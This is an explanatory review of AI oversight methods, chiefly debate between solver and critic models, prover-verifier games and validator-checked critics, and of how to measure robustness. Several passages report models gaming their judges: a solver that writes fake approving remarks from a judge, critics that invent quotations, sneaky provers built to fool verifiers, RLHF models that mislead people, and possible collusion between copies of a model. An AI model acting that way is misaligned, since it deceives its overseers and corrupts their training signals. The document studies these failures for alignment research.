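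| | Right answers that win | Wrong answers that win | Reward for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 90% | 95% | −5 points |
| Critic that usually exposes the flaw | 80% | 40% | +40 points |
| Critic that makes the judge reject almost everything | 3% | 2% | +1 point |

In the second row, the critic persuades the judge to reject some right answers, but the solver still gains a lot by being right, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. In the third row, the critic wins so often that the judge's votes carry almost no information about which answers are right.

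### Accuracy that held

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts alone and with training on the answer key:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

They treat the answer key as the best achievable reward and ask how much of the distance to it debate covers. With one more decimal place, the calculation is

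(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The 45% is uncertain because the answer-key figure of 77.3% comes from a single run, and its 95% interval extends down to about 75.9%. Debate would have recovered 66% of the gap if the true figure were about 75.9%, and 34% if it were about 78.7%, the same distance above the estimate.

The larger benefit came after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, but with the critic it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The judge's verdicts also kept agreeing with the answer key for much longer. On a task with no answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method whose accuracy doesn't fall if they train too long.

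Part of this stability may come from slower training. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could postpone reward hacking as well as improvement. But it doesn't easily explain the higher peak or the long flat stretch after it.

Without a critic, the solver also learned to add commentary in which it impersonated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, nine letters arrive in order on a pile, and a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders remain possible for the afternoon. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. The correct answer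 is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive after some of the others have been typed. Beneath its argument, the solver wrote imaginary remarks in which a critic found no flaws and a judge praised the logic. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

Such tricks may spread easily because they work on any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the solver trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while the solver trained on the judge's verdicts showed a smaller gap in reward between the two. They infer that learning to persuade a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, so even a few exploitable prompts in a training set could do wide damage.

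With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not develop the same impersonations. The critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. It also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these objections rarely won a majority of the votes.

The rewards mattered more than the instructions. The critic's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. In another experiment, the solver's instructions were to give convincing wrong answers, but its accuracy still recovered during training to about the usual peak.

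Kenton and colleagues also matched solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the solver for the first 40%, with no clear cycling. But the opponents were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slow return to much older strategies.

Two changes that needed no critic failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking. Making the solver set out its work in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

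### A weaker judge and an extra round

A judge that can't solve a problem should depend more on the debate. To test this, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. They also tried a longer debate in which the solver replied to the critique.

With a single critique, the weakened judge's verdicts were much less robust than the ordinary judge's. A critique still helped, and the reply helped further. With the reply, the weakened judge trained a solver nearly as accurate as the one the ordinary judge trained with a single critique. The ordinary judge gained nothing from the reply, perhaps because its verdicts were already robust.

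The final accuracy was good, but the arguments got worse, as the debaters learned to bluff as well as to find errors. Arguing before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver responded with capitals, bold type and accusations of its own.

### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic began writing much longer responses and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. The solver's accuracy collapsed. This pattern matches the third row of the invented table above. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge this way unless developers restrict it.

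The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to prepare for every attack in advance. The word limit offsets this advantage, but some errors take more than 150 words to explain, and a critic that can't explain them can't stop the solver from making them. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

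Even without an answer key, developers could notice a critic that wins every argument, because they would see it in the critic's rewards. But a critic that won slightly too often with bad arguments would be much harder to spot.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with open models. Kenton and colleagues recount that the solver became more accurate even though the critic learned to beat the solver with spurious objections. The critic attacked every solution in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the critic's final speech. The judge rejected more and more correct answers, and the same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

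Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. Even if the judge rejects most right answers, training still favors them as long as the judge rejects a larger share of wrong ones.

Several differences could explain why the judge held up better at DeepMind. The critic in the other experiment could write several hundred words, and it spoke last. When the DeepMind debates had a third speech, the solver gave it. The starting models also differed. The model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of its problems, but they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve. Some of its gain may therefore have come from learning to reason within that limit. These results also come from one set of runs, so they are better evidence that critics can exploit judges than of how much accuracy debate adds.

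### When a weak judge can use a critic

Developers can check whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts before training on them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this without training. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution and was not rewarded for winning. The judge was always a weaker model from the same family.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an update, adds mathematics to the original programming and logic puzzles. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

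| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Judge reads the solution only | Judge reads the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 0.719 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | 0.621 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 0.661 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | mathematics | 0.641 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | programming | 0.789 | 0.791 |
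| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | mathematics | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | 0.729 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | mathematics | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly helped in the first four rows. Elasky and colleagues count five successes, because they mainly compare debate with "consultancy", in which the solver argues further for its own answer and no one replies. By that comparison, debate also helped gpt-oss on mathematics. But in that case, consultancy had made the judge perform worse than it did after reading the solution alone, and debate only brought it back to that level.

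For programming and logic, Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the successes from the failures. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also has to check the critic's claims, but some judges stopped checking when a critic appeared. When gpt-oss-20b reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% of the time after a debate. The judges that benefited did so at least 91% of the time in full debates. The study had only five pairings, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so it can't show whether either would be enough alone.

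Where debate helped, it was mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The share they accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy, while they rejected about as many right solutions. For training, this is more useful than reducing false rejections, because accepting a wrong solution rewards a mistake instead of only withholding a deserved reward.

Even the judges that benefited may have been following the critic more than checking it. Qwen3.5-35B classified 88% of solutions correctly when the critic was right and only 47% when the critic was wrong, although the problems the critic got wrong were probably harder. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging is rubber-stamping. That does little harm if the critic is honest, but a critic trained to win would learn to exploit it. Julian Michael, a debate researcher, objected in a comment on the update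 that a critic free to agree makes the system "a scaffolded grader" and leaves the adversarial case untested.

Earlier work also leaves it unclear how much judges gain from debaters replying to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to argue assigned sides and found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate, while training one-sided consultants brought no such gain. But judges did nearly as well reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers as they did reading a debate, even though neither consultant had seen the other's case. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, replies added nothing.

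An experiment at DeepMind suggests that the judge can be the bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained critics with the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions learned to do it well, but one rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The model could tell whether a solution was correct but had trouble convincing the judge, possibly because the judge rarely changed its verdict or its votes were noisy.

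### Checking the critic's claim from outside

A critic can't win with a false objection if something reliable checks it. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds its training around such a check. The critic reads the policy's response and names one specific thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program will fail. An external validator then tests that claim. The critic earns 1 and the policy 0 if the fault is real, and the rewards are reversed if it isn't.

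The method treats a response as correct only if it passes every relevant check. Writing R = 1 for a passed check and R = 0 for a failed one,

response is correct = lowest R over all the checks

A perfect critic would always pick a check with the lowest R, so one test would settle whether the response was correct. Suppose a biography contains 25 facts, three of them wrong. Testing one fact at random would expose an error only 12% of the time. If a critic can pick out the facts most likely to be wrong, a single test is nearly as informative as testing all 25.

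For eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the validator checked the facts the critic chose against Wikipedia. This training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many calls to the validator. A policy trained on a conventional reward model reached 72.3%.

The training depended on the validator's verdicts, just as retraining an evaluator depends on its labels. When Wu and colleagues replaced the verdicts with random ones while training the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy ended at 60.7%, slightly below where it began.

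In debate, Kenton and colleagues' judge rules on the whole solution after reading an argument, so the argument's tone and length can sway the verdict. In RLAC, the critic has to prove only one narrow claim, and the validator rules on it regardless of how persuasively the critic puts it. But a policy can still exploit the validator's errors, and it learns nothing about faults that no validator can test, such as when an accurate biography is misleading.

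### Does the critic have to keep learning?

Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics did no better than the judge alone in preliminary runs, and conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different result in 2026 with a cheaper stand-in for training. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. A weaker judge scored every pair by how likely it thought the solution was to be correct. The researchers could then simulate a stronger critic by choosing more damaging critiques, and a stronger solver by choosing solutions that scored well after criticism:

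chosen solution = the one with the highest score after its most damaging critique

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the scores and lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no detectable further difference on any of the three tasks. A reply from the solver helped on programming and logic but hurt on formal proofs.

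The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment's solver never changes, so it can't learn how a frozen critic behaves and reuse an evasion on later problems. The researchers acknowledge this limit, and also that their sample was too small to detect a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

In RLAC, as the solver trained on programming over several rounds, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%. The tests became small variations on earlier ones, and the solver learned to avoid them. When the critic also kept learning, the share stayed above 39%.

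The benefit to the policy was less clear. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the policy solved 93.3% with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems. In biographies by Qwen3-4B, the frozen critic even had the slightly higher share of correct facts:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
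| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Learning critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The policy trained with the frozen critic removed errors partly by writing less, while the one trained with the learning critic removed nearly as many and also stated more correct facts. Both policies were much more accurate than before, so a frozen critic backed by a reliable check is still quite useful. The case for continuing to train the critic is strongest when the run is long enough for the policy to learn what the critic misses.

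### Stronger models and tasks without answers

Kenton and colleagues think debate has a better chance of keeping up with stronger models than retraining the reward model does, because the policy helps the judge. The solver and the critic are the same model, so when the solver gets better at mathematics, the critic does too. Retraining a reward model requires people to recognise and label new exploits, which becomes harder as the policy surpasses them.

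But a stronger critic is also better at deceiving a judge that hasn't improved. The DeepMind experiments used one policy and one main judge, so they can't show which effect grows faster. The closest test used a weakened judge, and the critic's bluffs often worked on it. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others that compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap in ability, but success in all four games declined as the stronger model's advantage grew.

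Debate also depends on the critic opposing the other debater. Kenton and colleagues warn that two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge. They propose using debate to train models that don't yet collude, in the hope that competing for reward will keep them from starting.

The biggest doubt concerns tasks with no checkable answer, which most need a judge. In mathematics, a critic can point to a line that doesn't follow, and the judge can check it. A complaint that an essay is shallow gives the judge much less to verify, so confidence or flattery may have more influence. But mathematics can be harder in one respect. The DeepMind judge ruled only on the final answer, so even after finding a faulty step it might have to solve the problem itself to determine whether the answer was wrong, whereas a judge that graded the reasoning could stop at that step.

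*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge exploitation an open challenge and tests panels of varied judges as a remedy. Panels could help when a critic exploits one judge's quirks, but less when all the judges are swayed by long or emphatic objections.

For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a proxy for the truth. But gpt-oss-120b gave top marks to refusals, which shows how such a test could go wrong. A debate experiment on essays or research plans would therefore also need people to read the responses.

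## Training a small verifier against honest and deceptive provers

In debate, the judge stays weak and a critic points out what it might miss. Prover-verifier games also train the judge, and they train the policy to write solutions that a weak judge can check. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed these games in 2021 and tried them on toy problems. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version with large language models, built at OpenAI.

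The judge in this game is the verifier, a small reward model that learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The policy is the prover, which plays a helpful or a sneaky role depending on its instructions. It earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, provided they are correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. An answer key determines which solutions are correct.

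### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues want the trained models to have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but not complete, and one that accepted everything would not be sound.

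They prove that an equilibrium of the game has both properties if the provers can write any solution and always respond as well as possible to the verifier. At equilibrium, the verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives. If it would accept some other wrong solution, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that one, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The soundness guarantee therefore depends on the sneaky prover finding the most convincing wrong solution to every problem, but a real sneaky prover finds only some of them.

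Training also reduces average error, but soundness concerns the error on each problem. A verifier with a 1% error rate might be wrong occasionally on many problems or every time on a few. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, therefore counted how often a verifier misjudged a program in all ten attempts. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Most versions of the game produced fewer of these consistent failures than training the verifier alone. Accuracy improved most, by around 11%, when the verifier could question the prover over several messages.

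### Rounds of training on school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school word problems. Their main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has two steps:

1. They train the verifier on right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover in both roles.

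Both models start every round from their original weights, so only the verifier's training data change from one round to the next.

The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. If v is how far a solution's verifier score lies above the batch average, the rewards are:

| Role | Solution | Reward if v is above zero | Reward otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | right | v | −1 |
| Helpful | wrong | −v | −1 |
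| Sneaky | wrong | v | −1 |
| Sneaky | right | −v | −1 |

This reward can favour a wrong solution even in the helpful role. A wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average gets −0.5, while a right one that scores below average gets −1. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which gave the prover the verifier's score only when the solution suited its role and −2 otherwise. It worked less well, probably because the two provers quickly developed different styles, so a verifier could learn to recognise who wrote a solution without learning to check it. Under the main reward, a tiny classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last. Under the stricter reward, they stayed easy to tell apart.

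With the main reward, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in later rounds to write wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), explains that each round's successful tricks become training data for the next verifier, so the prover has to find new ones.

The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set up the problem correctly but multiplied 5 by 9 to get 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was right, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three, and got 75.

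### New attackers of one kind

The helpful and sneaky provers shared weights, which might have slowed the sneaky one down. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate sneaky provers against the frozen verifiers from five rounds. They trained some on the main reward, some on the stricter one, and some on the verifier's score alone.

These attacks generally took longer against later verifiers, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fifth round.

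The Go experiments showed that training new attackers is a much better test than replaying old ones. But the attackers here were all provers from the same model family, trained by reinforcement learning. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are far from complete and suggest adding other automated attacks, including ones that use the verifier's weights. An attack that fails for 8,000 steps might also succeed later, as one did in Go.

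The method's success also depended on how much smaller the verifier was than the prover. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

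### Tests with human readers

Kirchner and colleagues hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for people to check. They gave solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one without a calculator or scratch paper.

For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew long, worked through the same problem several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Readers made nearly twice as many errors judging these highly optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, readers judged them about as accurately as the original model's, although the prover had become much better at mathematics.

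The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. Readers became worse at judging its solutions in later rounds, which would suggest that tricks that fool a small model also fool people. But this result comes from a pilot with ten readers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could also have lowered their accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

### The cost in accuracy

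The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the prover trained on correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. They suspect it arises partly because the prover has to use the same text to work out the problem and to explain the solution. Solving a hard problem may require trying several approaches, but a reader wants to see only the one that worked.

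Two later studies suggest that training for clearer reasoning doesn't have to lower accuracy. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a second model reaches the same answer from a policy's reasoning alone as it does when it can also read the question. Rewarding the policy for correct answers made this less likely on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding a reward for clearer reasoning fixed the problem without lowering accuracy. The test is much weaker than a soundness requirement, though, because reasoning that points clearly to a wrong answer also passes.

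In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial reasoning from 12 open models and measured how often they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.39. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

### One model to solve and another to explain

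*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, February 2026) separates solving a problem from making the solution checkable, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. Kim and Lee first train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work so that a verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, whether right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and it is shown the correct one so that it can avoid it.

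They used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, and tested accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

With the translator, the system solved about one fewer problem out of 1,024. Accuracy could hardly have fallen much, because the translator's task was to keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Copying the solver's text word for word would have scored 57.0%.

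The 22.3% probably overstates how much accuracy the older method loses. Kim and Lee changed the models, the training algorithm and parts of the rewards, and they stopped in the fourth round when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They put the original loss at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy instead of 80%. They note that their version of the older prover couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered its accuracy.

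It matters more whether the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier seems to have become more robust. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people. They observe that the faithful translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but their own example shows that this isn't enough to make a solution easy to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 42 and 126, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote nearly the same steps and answered 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

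### Why this race has better prospects

These games have an advantage over most of the other races because the verifier's training labels come from the answer key. A sneaky solution is labeled wrong however convincing it is, so retraining doesn't copy another model's blind spots. But the key covers only final answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labeled correct.

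Training also exposes the verifier to deliberate deception, because the sneaky prover searches for exploits in every round. The helpful prover's reward, by contrast, depends on giving correct answers.

Kirchner and colleagues tested a version without the honest and deceptive roles. They rewarded the prover only with the verifier's score until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then retrained the verifier using the answer key. Exploits again generally took longer to find in later rounds, so correct labels may account for much of the added robustness. The verifiers only sometimes became more robust to the other attacks. Readers showed no clear improvement, although that result comes from the flawed pilot.

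*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) used a similar race to train a model that checks individual steps. A generator alters a correct step from a reference solution. It earns 1 if the altered step is wrong and the checker accepts it, 0 if the checker catches it, and −1 if the step is still right. An ordinary program decides whether the step is right by comparing it with the reference. Half of the checker's training steps are correct, and the rest come from current and past generators.

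The checker was then used to guide other models through mathematics problems. Averaged over five benchmarks, four of these models scored about 2 to 3 percentage points higher than with a leading earlier checker. None of the four improved on the benchmark that matched the training data, so the gain came from less familiar problems. A robust checker is most useful on such problems because developers may not already have the answers.

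### When no one knows the answer

Without an answer key, developers can't reward the sneaky prover for being wrong, because they don't know when it is. One alternative is to add errors to a solution known to be correct. Hammond and Adam-Day had a model insert subtle bugs into working programs, then ran tests to confirm that the programs failed. This still requires a correct program and a way to confirm that the bugs make it fail.

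Rewarding persuasion alone can lead people to accept more wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on a reward learned from human preferences, then asked people to judge the answers within 3 to 10 minutes. The models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming.

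Experts' grades can sometimes replace an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier and a generator for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to look up. Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its grade came to theirs. Because the verifier could still give the right grade while inventing flaws, the researchers trained a second checker, also on experts' grades, to judge whether the flaws it reported were real.

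As the generator improved, the researchers automated the grading of new proofs. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the second checker reviewed any flaws it reported. A proof got a low grade if the second checker confirmed enough of the reported flaws, and full marks if no examination found a real flaw. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely.

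Experts gave the finished system's best proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, so the automatic grades can't have been badly wrong. But proofs are unusually easy to check, and the training didn't include a sneaky prover. A flaw that every check missed would have received full marks and become training data.

Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on many subjects with known answers would also make solutions clearer in subjects where answers aren't known, but they used only one dataset and didn't test this. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) shows what can happen when a verifier lacks the knowledge it needs. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, defended its answers to multiple-choice questions, and the verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged them. Neither model was trained for the game, and the prover was trying to answer correctly.

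| Questions | Accuracy of answers accepted without changes | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, harder expert questions | 15.2% | 22.3% |

On the harder questions, the answers that Haiku accepted were less likely to be right than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think it challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. On the same exam, a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 59.0% accuracy on accepted answers and 31.0% on the rest. The researchers suggest using this gap to detect when a verifier can't judge answers reliably. But calculating it requires knowing the correct answers, so developers couldn't use it on the tasks where they most need the warning.

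## How to tell real improvement from a better exploit

Sedoc and colleagues needed an answer key to discover that their verifier couldn't judge the hardest questions. Developers who train two models against each other have a similar problem, because their automatic scores come from the models they are trying to assess.

### Why the race's own scores can't settle it

If an attacker succeeds in half its attempts at every stage of training, both sides may be improving at the same pace, or both may have stopped learning. They may also be cycling, with each side returning to old strategies that the other can no longer beat.

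The success rate can't separate these cases because it depends only on the difference between the two sides. If a is the attacker's skill and d the defender's, a simple rating model gives

chance that the attack succeeds = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

An attacker and a defender of equal skill each win 50% of the time, whether both skills are 1 or both are 5, so a steady win rate doesn't show whether they have improved. A changing rate is just as ambiguous, because a defender's results can improve when its attacker gets stuck on a weak strategy, as may have happened in several rounds of the Go race.

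Training scores can mislead even when they come from ground truth. *CircuitLens* (2026) compares ways of selecting mathematics problems for training that rewards correct answers. The selection with the lowest final training reward (0.265) produced the best policy on a benchmark of grade-school problems (85.8%). The selection with the highest reward (0.775) did worse on competition problems than a random selection. Across all runs, the correlation between training reward and later accuracy was −0.18. Training reward partly reflects how hard the training problems are, and in an arms race the opponent keeps changing that difficulty.

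### Playing old checkpoints against new ones

A cross-play matrix can separate progress from cycling. Suppose developers save both sides at four points in training and test every attacker (A1 to A4) against every defender (D1 to D4). These invented figures show the percentage of attacks that succeed when both sides make steady progress:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
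| A2 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| A3 | 94 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| A4 | 98 | 94 | 80 | 50 |

Each new attacker has four times the odds of success that the previous one had against the same defender, and each new defender cuts the odds to a quarter. The second matrix shows a cycle, in which the fourth checkpoints have returned to the strategies of the first:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
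| A2 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| A3 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| A4 | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

The two matrices have identical diagonals, which hold the race's own results, and identical cells next to them. In both, each new attacker beats the previous defender 80% of the time, and each new defender limits the previous attacker to a 20% success rate. Only the cells further from the diagonal differ. The final defender stops 98% of the first attacker's attempts in one matrix and half in the other. Developers therefore need to compare checkpoints that are far apart. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics only 5% of a training run apart, which is like reading the cells next to the diagonal.

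If neither side had learned anything, every cell would be about 50. Real matrices are noisier than these. With 100 independent attempts per cell, a four-by-four matrix takes 1,600 attempts, and a measured rate of 50% still has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If a learned judge decides which attacks succeeded, its mistakes affect every cell too.

A matrix like the first one shows that the defender still resists old attacks, but not how it would handle an attack that neither side discovered. The matrix from the Go race looked reassuring, yet new attackers beat the final program.

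### Fresh adversaries and the meaning of zero failures

To look for undiscovered attacks, developers can freeze the final system and train a new adversary against it. The result means little without a compute budget, because "no attack worked" could describe an afternoon's effort or a year's. A useful result includes how much computation attacks needed to reach a chosen success rate, both before and after the race. The ratio shows how much harder the race made the system to attack. In Go, that ratio depended heavily on how much the program searched before each move.

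The number of training runs matters too, because a run can fail by chance. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a working attack, five runs will all fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success would take 14 runs. Several runs from the same starting model may also miss the same attacks, so varying the starting model and the attack method is more useful than repeating one setup.

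Developers often report how many attempts a system resisted. Suppose it resists all 300 attacks in a test. If its true failure rate were p and the attempts were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p for which that chance is at least 5% satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.0099

So we can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no failures, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. KataGo lost none of its 200 games against the repaired "gift" attack, which puts the limit at about 1.5%.

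That limit holds only for attacks drawn the same way as the test attacks. A style of attack might always work but make up only one in 10,000 of the attacks the test draws from. A sample of 300 would contain no examples of it 97% of the time. The measured failure rate would then be zero and the true rate on that mix would be 0.01%, well within the limit, but an attacker who knew the style would succeed every time.

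The attempts also have to be independent. If the 300 attacks are rewordings of ten ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the test has produced only ten results, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. OpenAI's withheld attacks for GPT-5.6 have a related weakness because they came from the same attacker as the training attacks.

### Hidden answers

Ground truth can expose both exploits that work on one evaluator and exploits that work on several, if neither the policy nor the evaluator has access to it. In one case, a hidden answer key revealed wrong arithmetic that judges from three model families had accepted. During an arms race, developers can mix in tasks with known answers, score the responses with the learned evaluator as usual, and compare its verdicts with the answer key.

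Only some tasks have an answer key, so a policy could improve on those while exploiting the evaluator on others, such as essays. The program that checks answers can also reject correct ones. Small differences in benchmark scores may not mean much. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, cites evidence that sampling settings, prompt format and random seeds can all change these scores.

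Researchers also disagree about what counts as improvement. Some have found that training raises the chance of solving a problem on the first try, but that the starting model solves more problems when both models get many attempts. Suppose the starting model has a 20% chance per attempt on each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance on the rest. It solves 16 problems on the first try, on average, and almost certainly all 80 within 50 tries. If training makes it solve 60 of those 80 every time and none of the others, first-try accuracy rises from 16% to 60%, but the number of problems it can solve falls from 80 to 60. This is a real gain for someone who wants one answer, though the model hasn't learned to solve anything new. Other researchers report that longer training can add new abilities, including solutions to problems that the starting model never solved within the tested number of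 attempts.

### Tracking the judge's agreement with the truth

With hidden answers, developers can also track how well the evaluator works as the policy changes. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiments as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient during training. They chose this measure because it uses all four combinations of verdict and truth, so it can reveal a judge that passes or rejects too many answers.

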